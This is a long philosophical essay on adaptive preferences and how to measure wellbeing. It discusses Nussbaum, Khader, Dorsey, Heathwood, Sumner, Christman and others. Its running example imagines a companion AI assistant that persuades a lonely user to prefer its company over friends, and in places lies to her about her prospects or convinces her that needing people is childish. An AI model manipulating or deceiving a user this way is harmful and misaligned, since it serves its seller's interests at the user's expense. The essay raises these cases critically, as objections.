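Marsh also asks how much testimony can establish. Anita, who was born deaf, says she is happy and values being deaf, and she is far better placed to know this than a hearing stranger. But if she adds that she would have been no better off hearing, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. Marsh says he is in the same position when he feels sure that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia. He thinks testimony is weakest as evidence that disabled people in general are no worse off, partly because disabled people disagree. Some people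 with brittle bones say they are happy but hate their disability. In one study he cites, 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped.

Even so, Marsh favours trusting what disabled people say about their lives, partly because the psychological processes that supposedly mislead them operate in everyone else too. People today live longer and have more money, freedom and education than people a century ago, but they are not clearly much happier, and most people soon recover their spirits after a misfortune. If adaptation discredits what disabled people say, the sceptic should doubt her own contentment just as much.

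This does not oblige us to accept whatever approval a helper produces. As Marsh points out, Barnes can still discount the testimony of a kidnap victim who has come to prefer having been kidnapped, if there is independent reason to think her condition makes her an unreliable witness. Evidence that an assistant had influenced Nora to secure her approval might be such a reason. Barnes objects to inferring that someone's approval must be distorted because her life looks bad from outside.

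### Nussbaum's list

Dorsey and Barnes leave their opponents with much the same task. Anyone who thinks an adapted judgement is mistaken because of what it approves has to say what is good for people, and defend it. Nussbaum takes on a political version of this task in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). She argues that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some objects of desire as more central than others, and that some existing preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". Her political theory rests on a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum remarks that many people over the ages have preferred not to grant women many of the functions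 on this list. A government that simply followed existing preferences would have to give weight to those preferences.

The items are capabilities so that governments will offer people options rather than dictate how they live. Someone who fasts beside a full larder still has the capability to be well nourished, which someone with nothing to eat lacks. Focusing on capabilities keeps the paternalism fairly mild. A state can build a school for Rukmini without making her attend, although it will be spending money on something she says she does not want.

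Approval cannot replace a missing capability. If Rukmini can't read, she lacks something Nussbaum thinks everyone should have, however content her husband has made her. Nussbaum's list applies less clearly to Nora, who keeps the capability for friendship in Comfort, since the groups still meet and she could still go. To find fault with Comfort, Nussbaum would probably have to appeal to practical reason, which she describes as the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Whether Comfort damaged this ability depends on how it persuaded Nora.

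The list also leaves it unclear what is wrong with Rukmini's own judgement. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum relies on the concept of adaptive preferences without giving a clear account of it. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy, and counts only the former as irrational. A government can therefore ignore Rukmini's indifference to schooling when it decides what girls are entitled to, without saying that she has misjudged her life. This is a good reason to build the school, but a helper still can't tell from it whether Rukmini's life is going well for her.

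### Khader and basic flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader gives a more definite account, on which a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it is incompatible with a person's basic welfare and causally related to the oppressive conditions in which it formed. One sign of the causal relation is that the preference would disappear if the person lived in better conditions or knew more of the facts.

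This does not condemn every surprising choice a poor woman makes. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, takes seriously the objection that what look like adaptive preferences may be culturally different ideas of the good life, or sensible responses to bad conditions. She recommends that outsiders attend to structural barriers and to the difficulty of moral judgement across cultures, and assume that people generally desire their own flourishing. A mother might eat least in her household because her husband would stop paying the school fees if she asked for more. She prefers being hungry with her children in school to being fed with them at home, but she would choose to have both food and schooling if she could, so it would be a mistake to say that she prefers being hungry. Those who defend preferences as a measure of welfare emphasize such cases because the remedy is to give her better options,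 not to correct her preferences.

Dorsey could object that incompatibility with basic welfare is enough to explain what is wrong with the preferences Khader describes, whatever their cause, since a freely formed preference for hunger would be just as bad for the person. Khader could accept this and say that a helper still needs to know the cause to decide what to do. For example, a lecture on nutrition is useless to a woman who refuses food because of something her husband will do.

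Trying to change such preferences still raises a worry about paternalism. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's 2011 book of that name, oppressed people further the conditions they have come to prefer, but it seems cruel or unfair to take from them what they claim to prefer. Khader's assumption that people desire their own flourishing eases this worry, because it gives a helper reason to expect that the person will welcome better conditions once she has them. But a helper could also persuade someone out of a preference and call the result an improvement. Khader can dispute that only because her standard of basic flourishing does not depend on the person's approval. That standard is a minimum, so if Nora has enough company to meet it, Khader's account does not settle whether a helper could make a dull hobby good for her by talking her into liking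 it.

### Approval of things worth approving

Parfit suggested that subjective and objective theories might each have half of the truth. On a hybrid view of this sort, something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she endorses it. This fits Heathwood's verdict that Ira's friendships did not benefit him while he was indifferent to them, and it does not imply that he would benefit from anything he came to like.

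A simple version calculates benefit by multiplying a thing's worth, from 0 to 10, by the person's endorsement of it, from 0 to 1. If Ira's friendships have a worth of 8 and his endorsement is 0, he gets no benefit from them. If somebody raises his endorsement to 0.5, his benefit is 4. If the assistant's company has a worth of only 2, raising Nora's endorsement from 0.1 to 1 increases her benefit from 0.2 to 2, and further persuasion can't increase it.

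On the hybrid view, a helper can create a benefit by creating approval, but the thing's worth limits how large that benefit can be. This seems right for Ira. If a friend helped him see what he was missing, we would not normally complain that the friend had only changed his attitude. Multiplying worth by endorsement matters because, if we added them, enough endorsement alone would make even a worthless thing beneficial.

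The hybrid theorist has a strong argument against paternalistically forcing good things on people, since a friendship that Ira only endures is worth nothing to him. For the same reason, she has a strong motive to try to change his attitudes, which can be just as intrusive. Her view is also harsh on people who love something worthless. If counting blades of grass has no worth, someone who happily spends her days doing it gets no benefit from it, though a hybrid theorist could reply that her enjoyment is worth something in itself.

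The hybrid theorist should apply the endorsement requirement only to benefits, not to harms. If something could harm a person only when it was bad and she also judged it bad, Mallory's torturers would again not harm her, because she believes that nothing is bad for anyone. Limiting the requirement to benefits gives people more say over what makes their lives go well than over what makes them go badly. This is a little odd, but much less odd than concluding that Mallory is unharmed.

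### Who chooses the list?

Nussbaum, Khader and the hybrid theorist all need somebody to decide what is worth having, and those who decide will often be richer and better educated than the people whose lives they assess. A critic can object that an objective standard is only the standard of whoever wrote it down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* identifies Alison Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power as one of the main objections to her approach.

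The objection conflates what is good for people with who gets to decide it. If malnutrition is bad for people, it is bad for them whoever says so, and a philosopher doesn't make health good by putting it on a list. But she may be wrong about other items, and even if she is right, she may not be entitled to impose them. Nussbaum's list includes affiliation, which Ira does not want. Marsh discusses hermits who resemble him, and observes that although many people feel sure that a hermit's life is lacking, it is hard to find a compelling argument for this, let alone one that would persuade a hermit.

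Subjectivists also have to make choices of this kind. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) notes that most of them count only the attitudes a person would have under ideal conditions, partly because people who adapt to oppression seem to attain less wellbeing. They must then decide which conditions are ideal. Requiring that a woman know the facts is less presumptuous than requiring that she want an education, but a demanding enough knowledge requirement could exclude nearly all of her actual attitudes.

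Consulting widely can reduce the problem. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and leaves each society to work out the details, and Khader keeps her standard minimal. But if the people consulted have themselves adapted to deprivation, they may leave off the list whatever they have learned to do without. If we consult only people who have not adapted, we have to identify them before we have the standard we need to do so.

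The choice of what is worth having is most dangerous when the helper makes it. If the company that sold Nora her assistant made that choice, it could assign companionship with an assistant a worth of 9. On the hybrid view, it would then need only her endorsement to report a large benefit.

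## Is changing a person's standard as good for her as changing her life?

If we trust nobody to draw up a list of what is worth having, we have only a person's life and her attitudes to it to go on. On desire theories and judgement-based theories alike, she is better off the more closely these match, and a helper can improve the match from either side. An assistant can find Nora the friends she values, or it can bring her to value the company she already has. Philosophers who compare the two routes mostly write about desires, but their argument applies to any attitude on which a theory makes a person's good depend:

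1. A person is better off the more closely her life matches her attitudes to it.
2. Changing her attitudes can bring about as close a match as changing her life can.
3. As far as her own good is concerned, she has most reason to do whatever would leave her best off.
4. So where both routes would lead to an equally close match, she has as much reason to change her attitudes as to change her life.

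A helper who cares only about her good seems to have the same reasons, and in practice they will often favour changing her attitudes, because that is quicker. Suppose Friends and Comfort would both raise Nora's rating of her life from 4 to 7, but making friends takes six months and persuading her that she doesn't need any takes almost no time. Over a year, her monthly ratings would add up to 6 × 4 + 6 × 7 = 66 with Friends and nearly 12 × 7 = 84 with Comfort.

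### Faith's pill

In *A Theory of Prudence*, Dorsey (2021) rejects the conclusion. His main example, first used in his 2019 article *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, is Faith, a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the final test, which she would pass, or take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. The pill changes her desires in the article and what she values in the book. Since Dorsey identifies valuing something with judging it good for oneself, the book's version applies directly to judgement-based theories.

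Dorsey thinks that Faith would be imprudent to take the pill, but he accepts that her life would go equally well if she did, because she would value being a pilot as much as she would otherwise have valued being an astronaut. So he grants the first two steps of the argument but denies the third, that she has most reason to do whatever would leave her best off.

Dorsey holds that a person's reasons come from the particular things that are good for her, not from how well off she is overall (her welfare score). In *A Plea for Prudence*, Brown illustrates the difference with the film *1917*, which he wishes he had never watched. If reasons come from welfare scores, Brown's reason to avoid the film was that he would have been better off without it. On Dorsey's view, his reason was that he would have been happier, assuming that happiness is good for him.

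This does not settle Faith's case, because being a pilot would also be good for her once she had taken the pill. So Dorsey adds the restriction that something cannot count in favour of an act if it would be good for the person only because she performed that act. Being an astronaut is good for Faith whichever option she chooses, but staying a pilot would be good for her only if she took the pill, so it gives her no reason to take it.

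The same restriction favours Friends over Comfort, because Nora already values friendship and would value the assistant's company as a substitute only if Comfort persuaded her to. But if the judgements that Comfort gives her would survive full consideration, Dorsey's theory still implies that Comfort leaves her better off than Friends would. That is a large concession, since the company that sold her the assistant could then truthfully advertise that it had made her better off. The theory denies only that her being better off is a reason to choose Comfort.

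This concession is hard to reconcile with the intuition behind the restriction. In the 2019 article, Dorsey also imagines choosing between pursuing his dream of Olympic-standard sport, with mixed success, and taking a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. The pill would give him the higher welfare score, but he thinks taking it would be a terrible tragedy. Many readers will agree, but probably because they think the pill would make him worse off, which Dorsey denies.

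### Thinking for longer

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, accepts the whole argument, including its conclusion. He is drawn to Dorsey's verdict on Faith, but he can't see how it could be more prudent for her to choose one future over another if she would be equally well off in both.

He argues that the contrast between goods and scores is irrelevant. Someone who holds that reasons come from good things can still count Faith's life as a pilot among them, and someone who holds that reasons come from scores can still advise her to become an astronaut. Henry Sidgwick described a view on which a person's future good is whatever she would now want if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of all her options. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on that view she would be better off as one. Heathwood's disagreement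 with Dorsey is therefore about the restriction.

To test the restriction, he replaces the pill with ordinary thinking. Faith prefers to become an astronaut, but if she thought about it a little longer, she would come to prefer staying a pilot. Thinking would then create the preference she went on to satisfy, just as the pill would, so the restriction implies that she has more reason to stop thinking and apply, which seems wrong.

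Dorsey could answer that his theory already takes account of what Faith would believe on full consideration, so if more thought would change her mind, perhaps she valued being a pilot all along. Heathwood blocks this answer by supposing that she already has all the relevant information and can fully imagine both lives. More thought would teach her nothing and would only make being a pilot appeal to her more. This makes the case less of a problem for Dorsey, since it is no longer obvious why anyone should think for longer. But Heathwood needs to claim only that she has no more reason to stop than to continue.

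Heathwood suspects that our reactions to the original case are distorted. People dislike mind-altering pills, being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot, and Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut, which matters if past desires count. So he invents another case, in which Riesen must paint his new house white or grey. Riesen prefers white, would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and will be glad of whichever colour he picks. Heathwood concludes that it doesn't matter which he picks, and few people would disagree.

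But Riesen has very little at stake. Faith would be giving up an ambition she has had for years, and this may be a good reason to refuse the pill rather than a distortion. Dorsey himself gives special weight to projects that unify a person's life, although, according to Heathwood, his argument about Faith does not depend on how long she has had her ambition. Someone who thinks the length of time matters can agree about Riesen and still tell Faith not to take the pill.

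Heathwood's most persuasive case is about Steven, who has major depression and will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. At present he doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take the drug that will make him prefer the cold. Dorsey's restriction cannot explain this, since living in a cold place will be good for Steven only if he takes that drug.

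So the attitudes a choice creates can, at least sometimes, count in its favour. This is also true if wellbeing depends on judgement, since Steven would be better off judging his climate good for him than judging it bad. But Steven has no existing attitude to the weather for the drug to replace, whereas Comfort would replace Nora's wish for friends.

### The addict's mornings

Parfit's example of the addictive drug shows what can go wrong if we count every created attitude. St. Jules (2024) quotes the full case in an online essay, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. You would rather not become addicted, you will always regret it, and if you go without a dose for an hour after waking, the craving becomes very painful. Parfit aims the example at summative theories, which add up all of a person's satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones. Suppose your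 craving has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3. Before the first injection, you get 3 points a day from not being an addict. Afterwards, you get 10 for the satisfied craving minus 3 for the frustrated wish, which leaves 7, so these theories imply that the supplier has made you better off.

Parfit suggests counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this version the injection harms you, because you would prefer a life without addiction. Sumner's theory gives a similar result, since it relies on the person's verdict on her life. But neither view implies that a stronger drug would harm you if it also made you glad to be an addict.

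Even if the supplier did you no good by addicting you, he surely does you some good each morning by bringing the next dose. A further puzzle is how thousands of doses can each benefit you when the injection that made you want them did not.

According to the philosopher Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, a frustrated desire is bad for a person, but a satisfied desire is no better for her than having no desire at all. If she wakes each morning craving a drug, a dose spares her the frustration but leaves her no better off than if she had never had the craving. Fehige therefore thinks we would do Kate no favour by painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red.

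Another answer is to count only the desires that a person has, or would have, without the helper's intervention. The following table applies these views to Nora. In this version, her desire for friends has a strength of 6. Comfort would replace it with a desire for the assistant's company, with a strength of 8, and then satisfy the new desire.

| What counts | Left alone | Friends | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
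| Satisfied and frustrated desires | −6 | 6 | 8 |
| Frustrated desires only | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfied and frustrated desires, but only those she would have anyway | −6 | 6 | −6 |

On Fehige's antifrustrationism, Comfort is as good for Nora as Friends. The desire that Comfort creates adds nothing to her good, but Comfort also removes her frustrated wish for friends, which benefits her as much as satisfying the wish would. The corresponding judgement-based theory would be that a person is worse off for judging something in her life bad for her, but no better off for judging it good. On that theory, a helper could do people all the good possible by talking them out of their complaints. Antifrustrationism also implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better than never having been born, and that a life with even one frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but few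 others will.

St. Jules defends a view of the kind in the last row. The political theorist Brian Barry had earlier proposed such a view about desires, on which we should satisfy people's preferences but be neutral about creating satisfied ones. St. Jules adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson. In it, Arneson is happily married to Sam and loves his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and spend his days happily reading about science. He would be even more satisfied with his life by every general measure. St. Jules thinks that taking the pill could still be worse for him if he would rather not take it.

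An obvious objection is that Arneson is neglecting his own future attitudes, as young people do when they fail to save for old age. St. Jules replies that the young will have those attitudes one day, whereas if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the attitudes it would have given him, so he neglects nothing he will ever care about. This seems to me the most convincing part of the view, and it applies to Nora too, because if the assistant never persuades her, she will never wish that it had.

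St. Jules includes judgements among the attitudes that count. In a judgement-based theory, this view would mean that approval adds to Nora's wellbeing only if it comes from a standard she would have had anyway. The second step of the argument would then fail, because changing her attitudes would no longer count as improving the match. The view also answers the original problem more directly than Dorsey does, because it implies that Comfort doesn't make Nora better off at all.

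The view has problems of its own. A newborn baby has no desires about its adult life, but a doctor who saves it seems to give it much more than the satisfaction of its current desires. If a friend takes you birdwatching and you come to love it, she seems to have done you some good. St. Jules could reply that you already wanted to find new things to enjoy. Most people do want this, but Steven does not.

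### Learning to want whatever happens

Forrester (2024) imagines an extreme case in *The Desire Machine*, where a machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes you want everything that actually happens. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a famous objection to hedonism, simulates a world that satisfies your desires, whereas Forrester's machine gives you desires that the real world already satisfies. Afterwards you are never frustrated, but you have no motive to change anything, and you sink into lethargy.

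Forrester thinks that entering the machine would plainly be bad for you, but that desire theorists are on a slippery slope towards recommending it. If we judge a change of desires only by the desires a person had beforehand, almost every change looks like a mistake, including those that come with growing up. If we judge it by the desires she has afterwards, she does best to acquire desires that are easy to satisfy, and the easiest are those the world has already satisfied.

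A desire theorist might insist that a person's desires should change only in ways that make them more coherent. This would rule out the machine because it changes desires too abruptly, but Forrester points out that it would also rule out much of the change in a person's desires between age five and adulthood. Coherence is also easy to achieve. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires, and a person who wants nothing has no conflicting desires. Even if coherence gave you a reason to stay out of the machine, you would still be better off inside it, which is the same awkward combination that Dorsey accepts.

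A similar machine could make you judge that everything in your life is good for you. Dorsey once proposed that people's judgements about lives they have lived could be used as data for working out what is good for them. Forrester objects that anyone who lived in the desire machine would judge that life better than an ordinary one, but that this judgement wouldn't make it better. He adds that each of us has lived only one life and so has only one such judgement to work with.

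On a simple judgement-based theory, the belief that your life is good for you makes itself true. If the machine made you believe that it was raining, you could discover your mistake by looking out of the window, but if it made you believe that your life was good for you, there would be no mistake to discover. The usual objection to implanting beliefs in people, that the beliefs may be false, therefore does not apply, and such a theory is no safer here just because beliefs, unlike desires, can be false. Dorsey's requirements of coherence and full consideration can expose confusion or a misconception, but the machine need not produce either.

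Forrester's own solution is to deny the first step of the argument, that a match is enough. On his view, desires can be more or less fitting, as fear is fitting only when the thing feared is dangerous, and the more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to a person's wellbeing. Wanting every injustice that occurs is not fitting, so satisfying that desire does you little or no good. He allows that what is fitting can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food. The theory is close to the hybrid view and brings back the problem of who decides what is worth wanting.

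### Coming to terms with a loss

These arguments might seem to count against a kind of help that most people value. Elena, the cellist with the injured hand, will never again play for more than 10 minutes a day. A counsellor could help her care more about her friends and less about music, which would raise her rating of her life from 4 to 6. By her present standard, her life would still rate a 4 whether or not she saw the counsellor.

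Heathwood can count the extra two points as a reason to see the counsellor. Dorsey and St. Jules cannot, but they don't have to advise Elena against it, because she already wants to sleep better and to stop crying whenever she hears a cello, and changing her values would help with both. In reply to a reader, St. Jules observes that people who change their own preferences through practice usually prefer to do so. Dorsey's and St. Jules's views both allow changing a person's attitudes, but they don't count the new attitudes in favour of the change.

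Even so, this restriction seems too strong for some losses. Anton, an invented widower, thinks that it would betray his wife to stop grieving. He doesn't want to feel better, and he wouldn't value anything a bereavement group could bring him. If he went, he would be glad of it within a year or two, and he would love his wife as much as ever. What he wants now is to have her back, and nobody can give him that. His future contentment seems to give him at least some reason to go.

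St. Jules mentions but does not accept a compromise on which created attitudes count but must bring a large enough gain to justify the change. If we require a gain of at least 3 points over the alternative, Comfort fails, because it gets Nora to 9, only 2 points more than Friends. But if the assistant were worse at finding friends, so that Friends got her only to 5, Comfort would pass, which means a helper could justify persuasion by being bad at other kinds of help.

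A better rule would count created attitudes unless they replace ones the helper could have satisfied. Steven has no existing attitude to the weather, and nobody can satisfy Anton's wish, so both may count their future contentment as a reason. Faith could become an astronaut and Nora could make friends, so the rule gives no weight to the attitudes that the pill or Comfort would create. The rule implies that Riesen has slightly more reason to choose white than to keep thinking. That is probably wrong, but his preference is so weak that this is a minor objection.

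Under this rule, much depends on whether a loss is permanent, and the helper may know more about that than the person does. If the assistant tells Nora that people her age hardly ever make new friends, she may accept its company and think she is coming to terms with a permanent loss, when a second visit to a local choir might have been enough for her to make friends.

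## Can requiring informed and autonomous judgement screen out manipulated approval?

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Nora that people her age hardly ever make new friends. She approves of its company, but would reconsider if she knew how many people had joined the local choir without knowing anybody. On Sumner's theory, her approval then does not count towards her wellbeing, because it depends on a mistake about something that matters to her. Sumner requires self-evaluations to be informed and autonomous so that people, rather than whoever influences them, are the authorities on their own good.

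### The information condition

Under Sumner's information condition, a self-evaluation counts only if further information would not change it. A person need not know everything about her life, only enough about the parts that clearly matter to her. Petersen describes the standard case of a businessman who believes at the end of his life that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is doing well. But his wife has been unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner has been embezzling. Hedonism implies that he had an excellent life. Sumner would accept whatever the man himself concluded on learning the truth, whether that his life was a farce or that it had been great anyway.

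People who discover such a deception are usually hurt and angry. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner thinks the only explanation for this reaction is that they cared how things really were, not just how they seemed. He accepts that people sometimes prefer a comfortable delusion. So under his condition, a helper who lies to Nora about her prospects does not benefit her unless she would be just as content with her life after finding out.

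Petersen objects that the condition also discounts misery. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he has counted to 10, reaches 10 and walks away. If you had known the gun was a toy, you would not have been terrified, so Sumner seems committed to saying that those seconds were not bad for you. Sumner could avoid this by applying the condition only to favourable judgements, which would still discount the approval that a lying helper obtains.

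### How much would she have to know?

In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins doubts that information is enough. Her "horizon problem" is that many people cannot see or appreciate what their own lives are like, because of their surroundings or their own psychology. She takes her main examples from two novels.

Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, grows up with a stepfather who sexually abuses her and then forces her to marry a man who beats her, makes her work like a slave and tells her she is stupid and ugly. She accepts this for years. She could have left him much earlier, but she does so only after getting to know two women who refuse to put up with such treatment.

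Quoyle, in E. Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, comes from an unloving family and marries Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with other men. He adores her and mourns her when she dies in a car crash while leaving him for good. His view of himself improves only after he moves to Newfoundland with a kind aunt, makes friends and finds he is good at writing a newspaper column.

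Celie and Quoyle both know the ordinary facts. Celie knows that some women leave violent husbands, and Quoyle knows he could get a divorce and change the lock. But Celie may have only a vague idea of how a woman manages on her own, and she greatly underestimates her abilities. A defender of the information condition might therefore ask what she would think if she knew everything, including her own talents. Hawkins allows the idea of a fully informed judge for the sake of argument, but the philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel argue that it is incoherent.

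Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises their argument. To be fully informed about a possible life, a person would have to experience it as she would if she were living it. To compare two lives, she would have to occupy both points of view at once, and some points of view exclude each other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, illustrates this. You can try liquorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person. But you need to be sympathetic to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and obtuse to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. A judge who could do both would have no settled character of her own on which to base a preference.

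Rosati also argues that even if such a judge existed, the actual person might have no reason to listen to her. In Norlin's comparison, a person who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Similarly, someone without empathy may not care what her empathetic, fully informed self wants for her. Railton had proposed that the informed self say what she would want her actual self to want, rather than what she wants for herself. Shemmer replies that the informed self would need some standard for adapting her own wants to another person's situation. We cannot tell her to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's wellbeing, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

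The objection about authority assumes something close to Heathwood's resonance constraint. Rosati gives five arguments for a view of this kind, and Sarch (2010) contends that all five fail. Sarch's criticism is little help to a judgement-based theorist, because her own theory depends on a similar connection. A better reply is Norlin's observation that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require total information. They do not apply to an account that requires a person to know whatever she is capable of knowing.

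Sumner's condition is modest in that the businessman has to learn about his wife and his partner but does not have to sample every other life he might have led. But this also makes it easier for Nora's assistant to win approval that meets the condition. Nora can read a true description of the choir without knowing what it would be like to have sung in it for a year with people who had become her friends, and the condition does not require her to know this.

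### When the facts change nothing

In a passage that Petersen quotes, Sumner says that the oppressed people Sen describes, such as the dominated housewife, "lack autonomy" because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered the standards by which they judge their lives. He does not think that information is the remedy. He objects that they never had the chance to form their own values, not that their values are objectively mistaken.

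Hawkins adds detail to the housewife's story to show why the facts might not help her. The men and boys in her community eat first, so she is malnourished, and she is usually exhausted and often lonely. She also believes that a woman should obey her husband. Learning exactly how women live elsewhere would undermine this belief if she held it only because she thought women less intelligent than men. It might also make her realise that she cannot have both obedience and a pleasant life, but it would not settle which she should give up. If she is committed enough to obedience, she will give up the pleasant life.

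Sumner cannot declare that obedience is bad for her, because his theory lets people decide for themselves what to value. Hawkins points out that any method he uses to sort judgements must also be one the person could recognise as an improvement. Almost everyone accepts that it is better to judge with the facts, but almost nobody would accept a rule that their own deepest values do not count. So Sumner looks at how the person acquired her values, hoping that she would reject the bad ones herself if she knew where they came from.

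Requiring informed and autonomous judgement sometimes screens out manipulated approval. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set among Hindu widows in the 1930s, custom forces the widows to live apart in poverty and beg for food. A young man tells Shakuntala, one of the older women, that people invented these rules to spare families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape. Shakuntala already knew how widows lived, but she learned from him why anyone had taught her that they should live that way.

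### Would she have resisted?

For an account of autonomy, Sumner looks mainly to the philosopher John Christman, who published a test for it in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions, which Christman stated for desires but which Hawkins applies to values. To find out whether a value is a person's own, we go through these steps:

1. Go back to the time when she was acquiring the value. If she was attending to how this was happening, did she resist? If she was not attending, would she have resisted if she had been?
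2. Check whether anything was inhibiting her self-reflection, such as a drug. If so, her failure to resist does not count, and we have to ask what she would have done without it.
3. Check that her reflection, real or imagined, is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

If she did not resist and would not have resisted under these conditions, the value is her own. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man despise his brother. The man would have resisted if he had understood what was happening, so his contempt fails the test. A student who comes to love geology through an enthusiastic teacher would probably have been happy to see this happening, so her love passes. The test does not restrict what the value can be, so a person can autonomously value obedience if she acquired that value in a way she would have accepted.

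The test suits Sumner because it relies on the person's own view of the influences on her, so nobody else has to decide which are acceptable.

### The trusting daughter

Hawkins argues that the test fails because it relies on the person's own view. Whether somebody would resist an influence depends on the values she already has. Suppose the obedient wife's loving parents forbade her to talk to or play with children from a minority group with different views about women. They sent her to a school that taught female obedience every day and severely punished girls who showed signs of thinking for themselves. Sumner and Christman would both call this upbringing oppressive. But would the girl have resisted it if she had paid attention to what was happening?

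Most readers would have objected, because they already think that one-sided teaching is suspicious and that adults who keep a child away from people who disagree with them may be hiding something. The girl does not think this. When she attends to what her parents and teachers are doing, she sees people she trusts teaching her what they believe. Because she trusts them and lacks the values that would make her object, her respect for obedience passes the test, even if she does not already believe that women are inferior.

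Adding the information condition does not help either. The grown woman's values passed the autonomy condition, so she has kept them and uses them to judge any new facts she learns.

Christman later changed the test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a value if she reflected on it in light of how she acquired it. She is alienated from a value if she experiences it as a constraint, almost as an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. For example, a woman might discover that she is a devoted revolutionary only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would then disavow her devotion, it is not autonomous. But a person can object to how she acquired something and still want to keep it. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) had already raised the possibility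 that he might love the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's techniques.

On its own, this change makes it even easier for the daughter's values to pass, since she feels no alienation from them. But Christman adds that her reflection must be free of distorting factors that guarantee its result, such as an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. The daughter's school limited her in this way. Hawkins mentions the later test but thinks the amendments make no difference to her argument. She seems to dismiss them too quickly, because this requirement gives Christman good reason to say that the daughter's acceptance of her values doesn't make them her own.

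But somebody must decide when an education is too restrictive. The daughter thinks hers was fine, and an outsider who values open inquiry will disagree. If the outsider's view settles the question, the test loses its main attraction for Sumner, which was that it relied only on her own view of the influences on her.

This reply does not apply to Hawkins's second version of the story, in which the parents use no oppressive methods. They value female obedience, and their daughter comes to value it too because she trusts them, which is how most children pick up most of their values. She ends up just as hungry and lonely. Hawkins thinks that stretching the notion of an oppressive upbringing to cover this case would miss the point, because a value can be entirely a person's own and still make her a poor judge of her life.

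Christman designed the later test to determine when citizens can speak for themselves in politics. He accepts that people are often wrong about their own motives and interests, but holds that even then "you always get to speak for yourself". Someone can have the right to speak for herself and still be mistaken about her good, so a test may be strict enough for Christman's purpose but not for Sumner's.

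Reflection can also err in the other direction, leading people to disown what is really theirs. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to his estranged wife. Because of his Christian upbringing, Jude tells himself he feels only a friend's concern for her, although he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of her leaving. The assistant could exploit this tendency by convincing Nora that needing other people is childish. She might then come to feel alienated from her own wish for friends.

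### Feeling worthless

The daughter's values came from other people, but Hawkins thinks the deeper problem with Celie and Quoyle is how they feel about themselves. After years of insults, Celie believes that she in particular is worthless, though she probably has no general view about whether women should obey men. She may recognise that other women have happier lives without thinking such a life would be better for her.

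If Celie were fully informed, she would know that she is intelligent, that many people could love her and that she is a talented seamstress. But she might still have a low opinion of herself. Highly talented people can spend years in therapy for low self-esteem, long after their successes have disproved any false beliefs they had about their talents.

A defender of Sumner could reply that Celie can feel unworthy of a better life and still think it would be good for her, just as a man can believe he doesn't deserve a prize and still know he would enjoy it. Sumner's theory also doesn't imply that Celie's life is going well, since she is not satisfied with it and desperately wants the beatings to stop. Hawkins accepts that she is not satisfied, but suspects that she rates her life much higher than she should because she compares it with what somebody stupid and talentless could expect. This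 is still a problem for a theory meant to measure how well off people are, but a smaller one than if Celie were content.

The autonomy condition might screen out Celie's judgement. If she had understood beforehand that her husband's cruelty would make her feel worthless, she might have tried to resist the feeling. So Hawkins retells Quoyle's story without any abuse. In this version he is rejection-sensitive, meaning that criticism, rudeness or being ignored hurts him much more than it hurts most people. Hawkins describes this as a fairly common trait, presumably inborn, and not a mental illness.

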